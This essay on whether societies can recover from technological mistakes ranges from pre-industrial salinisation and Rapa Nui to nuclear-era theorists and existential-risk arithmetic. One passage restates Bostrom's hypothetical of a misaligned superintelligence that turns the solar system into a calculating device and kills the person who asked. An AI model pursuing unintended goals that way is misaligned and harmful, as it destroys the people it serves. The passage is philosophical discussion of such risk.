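# Can Societies Recover from Technological Mistakes? The Pre-industrial, Industrial and Nuclear-Digital Eras, and Advanced AI

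## What does it mean to recover from a technological mistake?

People have usually learned to handle a technology by trial and error. They make a mistake, survive it and correct it, which works only while the harm stays limited. People learned this way before industrialisation (until about 1760), in the industrial era (about 1760 to 1945) and, with more to lose, in the era of nuclear weapons, computer networks and worldwide supply chains since 1945. The question now is whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could produce a mistake that leaves no chance of correction.

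A technological mistake is a harmful result of building, using or spreading a technology, which those responsible either did not intend or wrongly judged acceptable. The definition includes wrong judgements because many mistakes are things that somebody chose to do. For example, a factory owner may deliberately pour waste into a river, wrongly judging that the river could absorb it. The definition also covers a war that starts from a false alarm, but not a bomb's destruction of its target.

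Recoverability is the ability of a stated group to stop the harm of a mistake, restore what it values and act differently afterwards, within a stated time. Whether a group recovered can't be answered without specifying the group, what it values and the time. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse 1988), a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, describes a plant in Hopewell, Virginia, owned by Allied Chemical, that made the pesticide kepone. In 1975, workers there were found to have brain and liver disorders, and the plant was found to have been illegally discharging effluent into the James River for three years. The river closed to commercial fishing for several years. Allied Chemical was fined $5 million and had to give another $8 million to environmental research. The episode also helped to tighten safeguards for workers across the pesticide industry, which left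 the industry's safety practice better than before. The fishery did not recover within a single season, but it did over a long enough period. Any worker whose illness proved permanent never recovered. In larger cases too, a region may recover even though one of its towns disappears, and a society may recover even though some of its members died.

### The correction loop and the correction window

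Recovering from a technological mistake means noticing the harm, stopping it, repairing the damage and changing practice. These four steps make up the correction loop. Morone and Woodhouse describe a case in which the loop was completed. Soon after American growers took up inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed damage to their bees. Orchardists were sceptical, but they had a reason to listen because they needed the bees for pollination. Early entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers to spray only after the blossom was over, and orchardists quickly adopted the practice.

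The same family of sprays had a worse record with soil. Some farmers and experts suspected almost at once that the chemicals would damage fertility, but crop yields were good, reassuring tests got more publicity than worrying ones, and people were slow to stop spraying. By the 1920s some orchard soils held as much as 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural amount, and newly planted trees struggled to survive. When Morone and Woodhouse wrote some sixty years later, nobody had managed to repair the soil in some rice-growing parts of the Mississippi Valley, and the residue was still ruining plants.

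The correction window is the time between the start of a mistake and the point after which nobody can correct it. The basic condition for recovery is then a simple inequality:

time to notice + time to stop < correction window

Car engineers work with an exact version of this kind of recovery. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, requires a system to detect a fault and put itself into a safe state before the fault can cause a hazardous event. Mauser and Wagner (2024) explain in *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* that the detection time plus the reaction time must be less than the "fault tolerant time interval", which runs from the fault to the hazard. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) applies the same intervals to networks of connected devices and adds a last step, a post-mortem analysis to improve the next reaction. One weakness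 of the comparison with societies is that a society often learns how long it had to react only after that time has run out, while an engineer can work out the interval before the car leaves the factory.

The means of correction must also survive the mistake, however quickly they work. According to Mauser and Wagner, moving a car's functions from many scattered control units onto one central computer can shorten the reaction to a fault, but it creates a single point of failure, which designers then need redundant hardware or software to guard against. A country that relies on one agency, laboratory or communications network to handle its emergencies takes a similar risk, because it may respond very quickly only until an accident disables the responder.

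Both terms on the left of the inequality tend to be larger than people expect. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic explanation, the "dilemma of control". People can control a technology easily in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and once the harms are plain, control has become costly and slow. People therefore notice late, and the later they notice, the longer stopping takes. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) sets out and criticises this account. Collingridge preferred technologies that are "insensitive to error", where people can discover and remedy a wrong decision quickly and at little cost. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, also treats the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control separately. The arsenic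 case shows why this is sensible, since people had patchy knowledge for decades before there was control.

### Five conditions for recovery

Five conditions make it more likely that a group can complete the loop in time.

1. The mistake has limited reach. Morone and Woodhouse point out that some environmental policies are in effect trials on the whole globe, with billions of people potentially at risk, so that waiting for the errors to emerge is an unpromising strategy.
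2. The harm is slow enough. What counts is its speed relative to the evidence. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence on lead and asbestos took longer, while exposure went on.
3. There are unaffected outsiders who can help the victims or, at worst, carry on without them.
4. A means of correction works: somebody can detect the harm, somebody has the authority to halt it, and a remedy exists. Contaminated aquifers that need centuries to regenerate fail on the remedy, however well the authorities behave.
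5. There are spare resources. Correction uses money, labour and attention that the group must take from something else. With more than sixty thousand chemicals in commercial use in the United States in the 1980s, attention alone was scarce. Collingridge's list of features that make correction expensive includes long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

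The value of outsiders to recovery is easy to underrate. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) uses computer data to examine how something could last indefinitely. If each hard drive has a 50% chance of surviving any given year, and the owner adds one drive every year, keeps each in a separate place, and rebuilds any that fail from those that still work, the data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever. But that chance drops to zero if there is any constant yearly chance, however small, of an event that destroys all the drives together. Copies protect one another only to the extent that they fail independently. Ten towns below the same dam, for example, cannot rely on one another to rebuild after it fails, because the same flood could destroy them all.

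A mistake can still be correctable when some of these conditions aren't met. Morone and Woodhouse expected trial and error to do badly with pesticides because the delays were long and the damage irreversible, but they concluded that it had done better than they thought possible; the delays had slowed learning but not prevented it. They attributed this partly to the ecosystem being more resilient than anyone could reasonably have expected, which is a reason for caution about relying on that resilience again.

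### Bostrom's grid of risks

How much a failure to recover matters depends on who fails to recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope, the size of the group at risk, and intensity, how badly each member would fare. The group may be one person, a local population or all of humankind and its successors. An endurable outcome may be hugely destructive, but the victims can recover or find ways of coping. A terminal outcome kills them or permanently cripples them, so that they lose most of their potential to live the life they aspire to. Permanent enslavement and a life sentence in prison are both terminal on this definition.

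| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". When such an outcome occurs, it is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second definition refers to humanity rather than to all intelligent life from Earth, a slight difference that could matter with AI. If machines outlived humanity, intelligent life from Earth would survive, but under the second definition human extinction would still be an existential catastrophe, whatever the machines did afterwards.

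The two global cells differ in whether the damage is permanent. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, falls in the endurable cell because humanity could eventually recover, though Bostrom adds that either could be terminal for the people it persecuted. Collapse, meaning a large, lasting loss of population, political order and technical ability in a society, has no fixed place in the grid. A worldwide collapse is endurable if the survivors rebuild and terminal if they never do, and those living through it might have no way to tell which.

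*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets a needlessly high threshold for existential risk and so ranks mass suffering that humanity survives as less important. His own writing partly supports the objection. He says that an endurable risk can be very serious, but he also describes the worst catastrophes of the past, including world wars, as "mere ripples" from the point of view of humankind as a whole. The grid is therefore open to dispute as a ranking of what matters, but it is easier to defend as a way of asking who could still recover afterwards, provided that one takes the local row as seriously as the global one.

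Bostrom had already placed AI among the dangers in the global terminal cell, where he thinks the ordinary approach of trial and error fails. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and an AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. In Bostrom's example, people ask a misaligned superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. This would clearly be a technological mistake, since nobody wanted that outcome.

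### The arithmetic of repeated risks

A society will probably survive a small risk of ruin once, but probably not if it takes that risk many times. Suppose that each trial of some technology carries a 1% chance of ruin, meaning an outcome from which no one recovers. The chance of surviving n trials is 0.99 to the power of n, which is about 50% for 69 trials, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. Eubanks gives the general result that, with any constant risk above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero as the number of trials grows.

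The risk per trial therefore has to fall, but a falling risk may still be fatal. Number the trials from k = 2 and let trial k carry a risk of 1/k, so that the risks run a half, a third, a quarter and so on. The chance of surviving up to and including trial n is

(1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × … × ((n − 1)/n) = 1/n

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. That is 1% at trial 100 and 0.1% at trial 1,000, and it tends to zero. Now let the risk be 1/k² instead: a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth. Each factor 1 − 1/k² equals (k − 1)/k times (k + 1)/k, and similar cancelling leaves (n + 1)/(2n). That is 50.5% at trial 100, and it tends to one half.

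The two series lead to different outcomes even without the heavy risks at the start. If both begin at k = 101, the first trial carries a risk of about 1% in the first series and about 0.01% in the second. The chance of surviving to trial n in the first series is then 100/n, which still tends to zero. In the second, it settles at 100/101, or about 99%.

As long as no single trial means certain ruin, the chance of surviving all of them stays above zero exactly when the sum of their risks is finite. That sum grows without limit if the risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but never passes 0.65 if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic analysis of technology and survival, states the same condition for continuous time. A long future is possible only if the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per period, falls fast enough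 for its total over all future time to be finite.

A chance of survival that tends to zero over an endless future can still be high for the next few centuries. A 1% risk per trial is alarming mainly because it is so large. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a much smaller risk, an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) that natural disasters threaten humanity with extinction at a rate below one in 870,000 a year. Even at a constant one in 870,000, humanity would have about a 99.9% chance of lasting another thousand years.

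This arithmetic applies only to ruin. Mistakes that people survive do not multiply in the same way, and they are one of the main reasons later risks shrink at all, because a group that completes the correction loop enters the next trial with better practice. The arithmetic does not guarantee that groups learn fast enough to keep the sum of the risks finite.

A society could also stop experimenting, though this helps only with some risks. In the economist Chad Jones's "Russian roulette" model, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss, each new experiment carries a risk, so a society that stops experimenting adds no further risk. But a standing danger such as a nuclear arsenal adds risk every year, even if nobody invents anything. For dangers of this sort, permanent stagnation eventually makes catastrophe certain, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of the paper, conclude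 that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero. This conclusion holds only if later technology, or the wealth it brings, makes the world safer. They acknowledge that their simplest model gives no reason to expect this, but argue that richer societies will be willing to give up more consumption for safety.

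## Who has divided history by the ability to recover, and on what grounds?

For most of history no technology could have ruined all of humanity, so the risk of ruin could accumulate only for towns, peoples and kingdoms. Several writers have tried to say when this changed and why. None of them divides history into exactly the three eras used here, which combine arguments they made separately and for different purposes.

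### Running out of room

The mathematician John von Neumann worked on the American atomic bomb project and later sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (*Fortune*, June 1955), he argued that industrial societies had long depended on a "safety factor". From the mid-eighteenth to the early twentieth century, they could spread their activities over more territory and join into larger political units, and this growth absorbed the tensions that new technology created. By 1955, he thought, they had nearly run out of room to expand because the effects of technology were approaching a global scale.

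Von Neumann observed that people's reactions, habits and other physical and mental limits fix the pace of most processes. When machines and messages became faster, people therefore mainly used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, rather than to finish sooner.

Suppose, for example, that an official can wait ten days for a reply before deciding. If messengers cover 100 kilometres a day, the farthest office that can answer in time is 500 kilometres away. At 500 kilometres a day, the limit is 2,500 kilometres, and the official can supervise an area about twenty-five times as large, although each decision still takes ten days. At 4,000 kilometres a day, the official can reach any place on Earth, since none is more than about 20,000 kilometres away. Beyond that speed there is no more territory to add, so faster messengers can only shorten the wait.

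While the area was still growing, mistakes became larger without necessarily becoming faster, and they usually left some places unaffected. Von Neumann thought the limit appeared first in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major military reverse, and only Russia still could. With nuclear weapons, he feared, even a minor invention could prove decisive before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure. In a shorter piece, *Defense in Atomic War*, he argued that knowing how to counter each of an enemy's fifty possible tricks isn't enough unless one can do so almost as soon as it is used. In terms of the inequality for recovery, the correction window had shrunk towards zero, but people still needed time to notice and respond.

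Von Neumann's account leaves out the people who already lived where the industrial powers expanded. For many of them, the expansion he counted as a safety factor was itself a disaster. His claim is reasonable for an industrial country with somewhere to expand, but much less so for the peoples it conquered.

He rejected a ban on the most dangerous inventions. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related for anyone to separate them for long. Military secrecy had separated them for perhaps five years at a time, which may be long enough to help an army, but a ban would have to last. It would also have to hold everywhere, because any country that broke it would gain a military advantage. An authority strong enough to enforce it worldwide could exist only if nations had already settled their main quarrels. He also doubted that people would accept a ban until the disasters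 they feared had happened.

The historian Michael Bess (2022), in *Planet in Peril*, objects to the idea that a feasible technology is bound to spread. Engineers built supersonic airliners, but the planes were far too expensive to operate, and today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s. This is weak evidence against von Neumann. Supersonic travel lost money, so an airline that gave it up had little to fear from a rival that kept it, but a government has much more to fear if it gives up a weapon that its rivals keep.

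Von Neumann would have preferred to end war, but he noted that the revulsion against it after the First World War had not withstood a serious crisis twenty years later. He settled for "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made with patience, flexibility and intelligence. This fits awkwardly with the rest of his essay, because that method is good when people can correct a wrong decision, and he had just argued that with nuclear weapons they might not have time to.

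### Hazards that nobody can insure

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck put the break later, on different grounds. In the first chapter of *Risk Society* (published in German in 1986), *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, he concedes that risk is old. But Columbus's risks were personal, whereas nuclear fission and radioactive waste endanger people everywhere. Beck also contrasts hazards that people could see or smell with ones they cannot. Sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century reportedly choked on its fumes before they could drown. Nobody can smell radiation or the traces of pesticide in breast milk, so victims depend on instruments and experts to learn that something is wrong.

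Mythen's critical introduction, *Ulrich Beck*, sets out the three epochs that Beck describes. Pre-industrial people faced droughts, famines and plagues, which they commonly blamed on gods, demons or nature. Industrial society, which on this account covers roughly the first two thirds of the twentieth century, added man-made dangers, such as injuries at work, and developed insurance, welfare and health systems to manage them. In the risk society, which began in the 1970s in Britain and Germany, the dangers exceed what those systems can manage. Beck himself dated the start of the transition to the risk society in West Germany to the early 1970s at the latest, but wrote that his contemporaries did not yet live in one, because old conflicts over wealth overlapped with new ones over risk.

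Insurance matters to this argument because it is a way of repairing damage. To set a premium, an insurer needs a record of similar accidents, and each loss must be small compared with the total that customers pay in. Factory injuries meet both requirements, but a reactor explosion meets neither, since there are few past cases to learn from and the damage may exceed any fund. As Mythen notes, the economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of cases, and uncertainty, where they do not. At the height of the crisis over "mad cow disease" (BSE), experts' estimates of how many people would develop the human form ranged from 100 to 1 million, which is too wide a range for anyone to set a sensible premium.

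Beck overstates his main example when he writes that nuclear plants "are not privately insured or insurable". Private insurers do cover them, up to limits that governments set, but none promises to pay for the worst accident, so a weaker form of his claim holds. His point about time is stronger, because a nuclear accident can harm people who are born years later and far away. In an essay for The Hedgehog Review, he describes an American commission that looked for a way to warn people 10,000 years from now about buried nuclear waste. Its members studied Stonehenge, the pyramids and the reception of Homer and the Bible, but none of these went back more than a few thousand years, and the commission found no solution. In *World at Risk*, which gives the later version of his theory, Beck says that global risks have no fixed place and that nobody can calculate or compensate for them.

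Sociologists and historians have raised several objections to Beck's argument. Rasborg (2001), in *From Industrial Modernity to Risk Modernity?*, points out that people have always faced earthquakes, floods and plague, and that life is in some respects safer than a century ago. Beck could accept both points, because his argument is about the worst possible accident, which can become worse even as everyday life becomes safer.

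Rasborg's other complaint, that Beck conflates risk and danger, is more useful for thinking about recovery. The consequences of an action are a risk for whoever decides on it and a danger for those it merely affects. The American orchardists had reason to heed the beekeepers because they needed the bees, but a decision-maker who never suffers the consequences has less reason to listen. Beck expects modern hazards to eventually harm the people who profit from them, but if that takes decades, the harm may come too late to change anyone's mind.

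The hardest objection comes from nineteenth-century history. Fressoz (2007), in *Beck Back in the 19th Century*, shows that people then already worried about technological harm that was global, uncertain and irreversible. In 1855 Eugène Huzar, a French lawyer, published a book whose title translates as *The End of the World through Science*. Soon afterwards he predicted that in one or two centuries railways, steamships and factories would emit billions of tons of carbon dioxide, which might disturb the harmony of the world. He also wondered whether coal mining might tilt the Earth's axis. He wanted scientists to prove a canal or a mine harmless before anyone dug it. Much later the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who defended trial and error, called such demands "trial without error". Huzar's first book had enough readers to go through three editions by 1865.

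When doctors began vaccinating against smallpox in France in 1800, one opponent, Marcus Herz, wanted them to stop for eight or ten years and watch the people they had already vaccinated. He thought they might then vaccinate another 100,000, but should make the practice universal only if it still looked safe after a generation. In 1836 the scientist and politician François Arago warned the French parliament that clearing forests might turn a temperate climate into an extreme one. Fressoz argues that disputes like these helped make technologies safer, and that historians have been wrong to dismiss them as resistance to progress.

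This evidence refutes the idea that earlier generations trusted progress and only recent ones learned to doubt it. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the hazards themselves changed, because people can fear a global catastrophe without being able to cause one. Huzar's worry about carbon dioxide, unlike his worry about the Earth's axis, had a real basis. By 1955 von Neumann could write that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. At least one global hazard therefore began in the industrial era, long before anybody had to deal with its effects, so 1945 cannot be a clean boundary for every kind of harm.

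### Power and foresight

Huzar explained his gloom by the principle that scientists learn from experiments, and so only after the fact. They therefore cannot foresee everything that the growing power of science will do. Two German philosophers developed a similar idea after 1945, apparently without knowing of him.

Günther Anders argued in *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956) that people can make far more than they can imagine or feel, which he called the "Promethean gap". They can kill hundreds of thousands of people with bombs, for example, but cannot mourn that many. He dated a new age from the bombing of Hiroshima. Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), focused more on knowledge than on feeling. He argued that older ethics dealt with neighbours and the near future because human action did not reach much further. Modern technology affects distant places and later generations,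 but people's ability to predict its effects lags behind their ability to produce them. He concluded that when the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to a forecast of doom than to one of bliss.

Both arguments are about noticing harm, the first step of the correction loop. Jonas's rule would make people act before they notice any harm, which is sensible if the harm would be irreversible but gives up a lot if it wouldn't. If the French had followed such a rule in 1800, Herz would have had his way, and a generation of children would have gone without protection from smallpox.

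### Bostrom's case against learning afterwards

Bostrom divides history at the middle of the twentieth century. He thinks the only significant risk to humanity's existence before then was an asteroid or comet impact, which nobody could have done anything about. He counts the first atomic test, in July 1945, as the first human-made existential risk, because some people had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

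The fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere is a weak reason to choose 1945 as the dividing date. Bostrom accepts that ignition was physically impossible and relies on the doubts people had at the time. But Bess reports that the physicist Hans Bethe, who had examined the question, later said the idea never occurred to him on the day of the test. The American and Soviet arsenals, which Bostrom considers a much greater risk, are a better reason for a dividing date, though they would put it some years after 1945.

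Bostrom's argument against trial and error is more important than the date. After an existential catastrophe, nobody can limit the damage or learn from it. He adds that existing habits and institutions are a poor guide to such risks, because people formed them through disasters that humanity survived, such as wars, epidemics and the Chernobyl accident. Countries are also likely to provide too little protection, since each benefits even if it contributes nothing and is tempted to leave the expense to the others. He concludes that people must anticipate such threats and pay for prevention in advance. He recognises that foresight alone may not be enough, since people predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway.

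The core of Bostrom's argument is close to true by definition, because nobody can learn from a mistake that leaves no survivors. But people can still learn from smaller errors with the same technology. If someone catches a false warning of a missile attack in time, for example, people can change their procedures afterward. Bostrom's argument leaves open how much people can learn from such errors, which depends on how closely they resemble the fatal one.

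*Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that an existential outcome may come from many interacting weaknesses in society, some of which would hardly seem worth attention on their own. If so, there may be plenty of chances to correct these weaknesses, but people are less likely to take them because no single weakness looks like an existential threat.

### Fuller's objection

The sociologist Steve Fuller rejects the idea of existential risk almost entirely. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argues that humans are not powerful enough to build a weapon that could annihilate everyone, and "not so weak as to be unable to recover" from the errors that science and technology normally produce. He compares concern about existential risk to Pascal's wager, in which people act on something they think very unlikely because the penalty would be enormous.

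Fuller prefers the approach of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Kahn asked how people would rebuild after a nuclear war that killed, say, a quarter to a half of the world's population. Fuller argues that societies should develop the technologies they would need on the day after, and that they would benefit from them even if the disaster never came. His example is the internet, which he describes as a network meant to keep working if a nuclear attack disabled the telephone system. Because he thinks the worst shocks are the ones nobody foresaw, he also favours things that are easy to repair over things engineered to withstand every foreseeable stress.

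Fuller is right that a terrible catastrophe need not be terminal. If half of humanity died, the other half might well rebuild, and a society that had prepared would have a better chance. His advice about repairs is good for any disaster that leaves survivors. But Kahn's case can't support the general claim. Bess distinguishes five levels of harm: the loss of a city, the loss of large parts of a continent, a return to the Stone Age, human extinction and the end of all life. Kahn's survivors are around the second or third level. At the fourth, nobody is left to recover, so the general claim depends on Fuller's other claim, that people lack the power to cause that much harm. He asserts this without arguing for it, and it would need a new defence for each new technology.

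For Bostrom, humanity's survival of every disaster so far can't show whether past dangers were slight or severe, because anyone who examines that record must belong to a species that survived. The history of particular peoples is better evidence because outsiders can record a people's failure to survive. Bostrom mentions several American Indian nations that were wiped out by genocide. Genocide isn't a technological mistake, but these cases show that human groups do not always recover.

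Fuller also relies on the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's idea of the "relative advantage of backwardness": countries that industrialise later can do so faster because they learn from those that went first. Fuller expects survivors of a global catastrophe to benefit in the same way from the civilisation before them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because late industrialisers could buy machines, borrow money and hire engineers from functioning industrial countries, while survivors of a worldwide collapse would have only what the earlier civilisation left behind.

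### Where the lines fall

| Author | When recovery became doubtful | Why | Conditions for recovery at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | Plainly by the 1940s, with signs from 1914 | No more room to spread, and too little time to respond | Limited reach, slow harm |
| Beck | From the early 1970s | Nobody can sense, calculate or fully compensate for the harm | Limited reach, a working means of correction |
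| Anders | August 1945 | People cannot imagine what they are able to do | A working means of correction (noticing the harm) |
| Jonas | With modern technology, no single date | Power reaches further than prediction | Limited reach, a working means of correction |
| Bostrom | The mid-twentieth century | Nobody would be left to learn | Unaffected outsiders |
| Fuller | It has not | Survivors can rebuild if they prepare | Unaffected outsiders, spare resources |

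All of these writers except Fuller agree that the effects of technology outgrew some limit. For von Neumann, the limits were the size of the planet and the speed of human reactions. For Beck, the limit was institutions' ability to calculate risks and compensate for damage, and for Anders and Jonas it was the human capacity to imagine or predict technology's effects. Bostrom's version is the simplest, that no second humanity exists to carry on if this one fails. Even Fuller agrees that people should prepare before the disaster.

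The dates differ because they mark different dangers. The year 1945 is a reasonable starting date for the danger from weapons that could destroy a civilisation in an afternoon, but the danger from pollutants that build up over a century began earlier, with coal.

The earlier boundary, at about 1760, has much less support. Von Neumann begins his account in the mid-eighteenth century and says little about earlier periods. Mythen finds the history in Beck's scheme fairly thin, and Bostrom treats all of history before the atomic bomb as a single period. None of the three schemes was based on a test of whether people before industrialisation could usually recover from their technological mistakes. That is an empirical question, and some societies did not recover.

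## Could pre-industrial societies recover from their mistakes?

Technological mistakes before about 1760 had a limited reach, which spared people elsewhere but did not ensure recovery where the harm occurred. The people affected could still lose their soil, a skill or an animal for good.

### Salt in southern Mesopotamia

In 1958 the Assyriologist Thorkild Jacobsen and the archaeologist Robert McC. Adams argued in *Science* that farmers in southern Mesopotamia, now southern Iraq, had gradually ruined their soil by irrigating it. They thought the damage helped explain why political power moved north to Babylon in the second millennium BC.

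Altaweel's *Simulating the Effects of Salinization on Irrigation Agriculture in Southern Mesopotamia* describes how salt builds up in irrigated fields. River water contains a little dissolved salt. When farmers irrigate a field with this water, plants take up some of it, the sun evaporates much of the rest, and the salt stays behind. Rain or extra irrigation can wash the salt down below the roots, which is called leaching. But on a flat plain with poor drainage, the extra water raises the water table, the level below which the ground is saturated. Once the water table is near the surface, salty water rises through the pores of the soil, evaporates, and leaves more salt among the roots. Flooding a field to remove salt can therefore make it saltier unless the water drains away.

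Jacobsen and Adams traced the trouble around the city of Girsu to a canal that its ruler, Entemena, built in about 2400 BC. He was quarrelling with the neighbouring city of Umma over water, and the canal brought in a separate supply from the Tigris. This solved the political problem, but it gave farmers so much water that they over-irrigated and the water table rose.

The evidence for what followed comes mostly from written records of crops. Barley tolerates salt better than wheat. By about 2350 BC, barley covered 80% of the fields, emmer (an old kind of wheat) 15%, and other wheat less than 1%. About three centuries later, barley's share was 97.8%. Yields also fell, from 2,537 litres per hectare in about 2400 BC to 1,460 in about 2100 BC. By about 1700 BC they averaged 897 litres at Larsa, but Larsa is in another part of the plain, so this figure doesn't continue the same series.

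Marvin Powell, a historian of Mesopotamia, objected in 1985 that farmers knew how to manage salt by leaching fields and leaving them fallow, and that salt may never have been a serious problem. The plain's normal yield is also unclear. Artzy and Hillel replied in *A defense of the theory of progressive soil salinization* (1988) by describing how irrigation degrades poorly drained valleys in dry regions.

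Altaweel simulated 266 blocks of fields around the cities of Nippur and Uruk over 200 years to test how much the farmers' methods could have achieved. If farmers left each field fallow every other year, the low-lying fields with the worst drainage stopped producing within about 40 years. If they instead rested a field for longer whenever its yield had fallen by a fifth, average yields on the low fields near Nippur rose from about 5% of what salt-free soil would give to 58%. But this stopped working when the irrigation water became much saltier. At three and a half times the original salinity, even the best-drained fields near Nippur produced only 30% of a salt-free yield.

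The land could therefore have deteriorated, as Jacobsen and Adams argued, even if Powell is right that farmers knew the remedy. Fallowing requires spare land, and a city that needs grain from nearly every field this year can rest few of them. The archaeologist McGuire Gibson argued in 1974 that demands from the state pushed farmers to crop land they knew should lie fallow.

The number and total area of settlements in the south fell over roughly the first half of the second millennium BC. Salt may not explain the whole decline, because wars and shifting rivers may also have contributed. Mesopotamian civilisation continued further north. Switching to barley was a real correction that let southern farmers live with the salt, but it did not remove the salt, and much of the plain is still prone to it today.

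### A count of 154 downturns

In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) compared 154 population downturns in 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, spanning 30,000 years. The study covers downturns of every kind rather than technological mistakes specifically. Environmental changes such as drought explain 48, a mixture of cultural and environmental causes explains 33, and 65 have no clear cause.

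There are no prehistoric censuses, so the study used radiocarbon dates to estimate changes in population. Each dated piece of charcoal or bone has a range of likely ages. Adding up these ranges for a whole region gives a curve that should be higher when more people were lighting fires and leaving rubbish. The study fitted a model of steady growth to each region and counted a downturn whenever the curve fell below the model's range.

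The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 of them lasted more than 500 years. In 86% of cases the curve was still below its starting level at the end, because a downturn counts as over once the curve is back within the expected range. To measure recovery, they compared the level at the start (b), at the lowest point (x) and at the end (e):

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

A score of 1 means a full recovery and 0 means none. For example, a population that fell from 100 to 40 and had climbed back to 87 by the end would score 120/73 − 1, or about 0.64, which was the median. The typical population had thus regained nearly four fifths of what it had lost. That is a substantial recovery, but it took so long that few people who saw the start of a typical downturn would have lived to see its end. (It also says little about how long an industrial society would need to rebuild.)

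The study's main finding is that populations with more frequent downturns lost less in each one and recovered more. The researchers speculate that survivors learned about their land and passed the knowledge on. But part of the pattern may come from how they measured frequency. They numbered the downturns in each region in order, then divided each downturn's number by its length. The tenth downturn in a region scores 500 per thousand years if it lasted 20 years, but only 50 if it lasted 200. Short downturns therefore count as more frequent, and they may be shallower even if nobody learned from earlier ones.

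Riris and colleagues left out studies that reported no downturns, so their sample cannot show how often populations avoided them. A region's curve can also recover because newcomers settle on land whose earlier inhabitants died or left, so a recovery in the curve does not always mean that the earlier inhabitants recovered.

### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui (Easter Island) is more than 1,900 kilometres from the nearest inhabited island, and for a long time it was the standard example of a society that destroyed itself. The University of Arizona's *Study challenges popular idea that Easter Islanders committed 'ecocide'* cites Jared Diamond's 2005 book *Collapse* as one popular version of this story. In the usual telling, the population grew to about 15,000, and the islanders cut down their palm forest, ran out of food and fell into war and cannibalism in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s estimated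 the population at 1,500 to 3,000, supposedly the survivors.

If so many people had died, later islanders' DNA should show it, because a few survivors can pass on only part of the earlier genetic variety. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who were probably born before the 1860s and simulated many possible population histories. The genomes suggest a population that was small when people first settled the island and then grew steadily. Simulations in which a later crash left only 10% to 50% of the population alive fitted the genomes badly, and the best fit had no crash.

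This is strong evidence against the older story, in which 80% to 90% of the islanders died, but weaker evidence against a modest decline. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, used 244 radiocarbon dates to argue that the population did fall before Europeans arrived, between about 1450 and 1550, as a changing climate reduced the food available per person. But *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* found that sampling error and calibration could produce dips like this in the island's radiocarbon curve. None of the paper's models includes a collapse before European contact, though there are too few dates to tell which model is best. If the population did fall, the genomes suggest that well over half of the islanders survived.

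Researchers have used the islanders' farming to estimate their numbers. The islanders covered fields with stones, which kept the soil moist and added nutrients. In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (2024), Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues used satellite images and found only 0.76 square kilometres of these rock gardens, where an earlier survey had estimated at least 4.9. They conclude that the island could support about 3,000 people, but this figure is hard to rely on because 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares and their calculation uses 760. The smaller garden area is still evidence against a very large population, but we can't work out the population's size from it.

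Drought makes it even harder to blame the islanders for what changed. Balascio, Bradley and colleagues studied plant waxes preserved in wetland mud and found that a long dry period began on the island in the mid-sixteenth century. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* reports that annual rainfall fell by roughly 600 to 800 millimetres. At about the same time, people built fewer ceremonial platforms and took up new rituals, though archaeologists still dispute the exact order of events.

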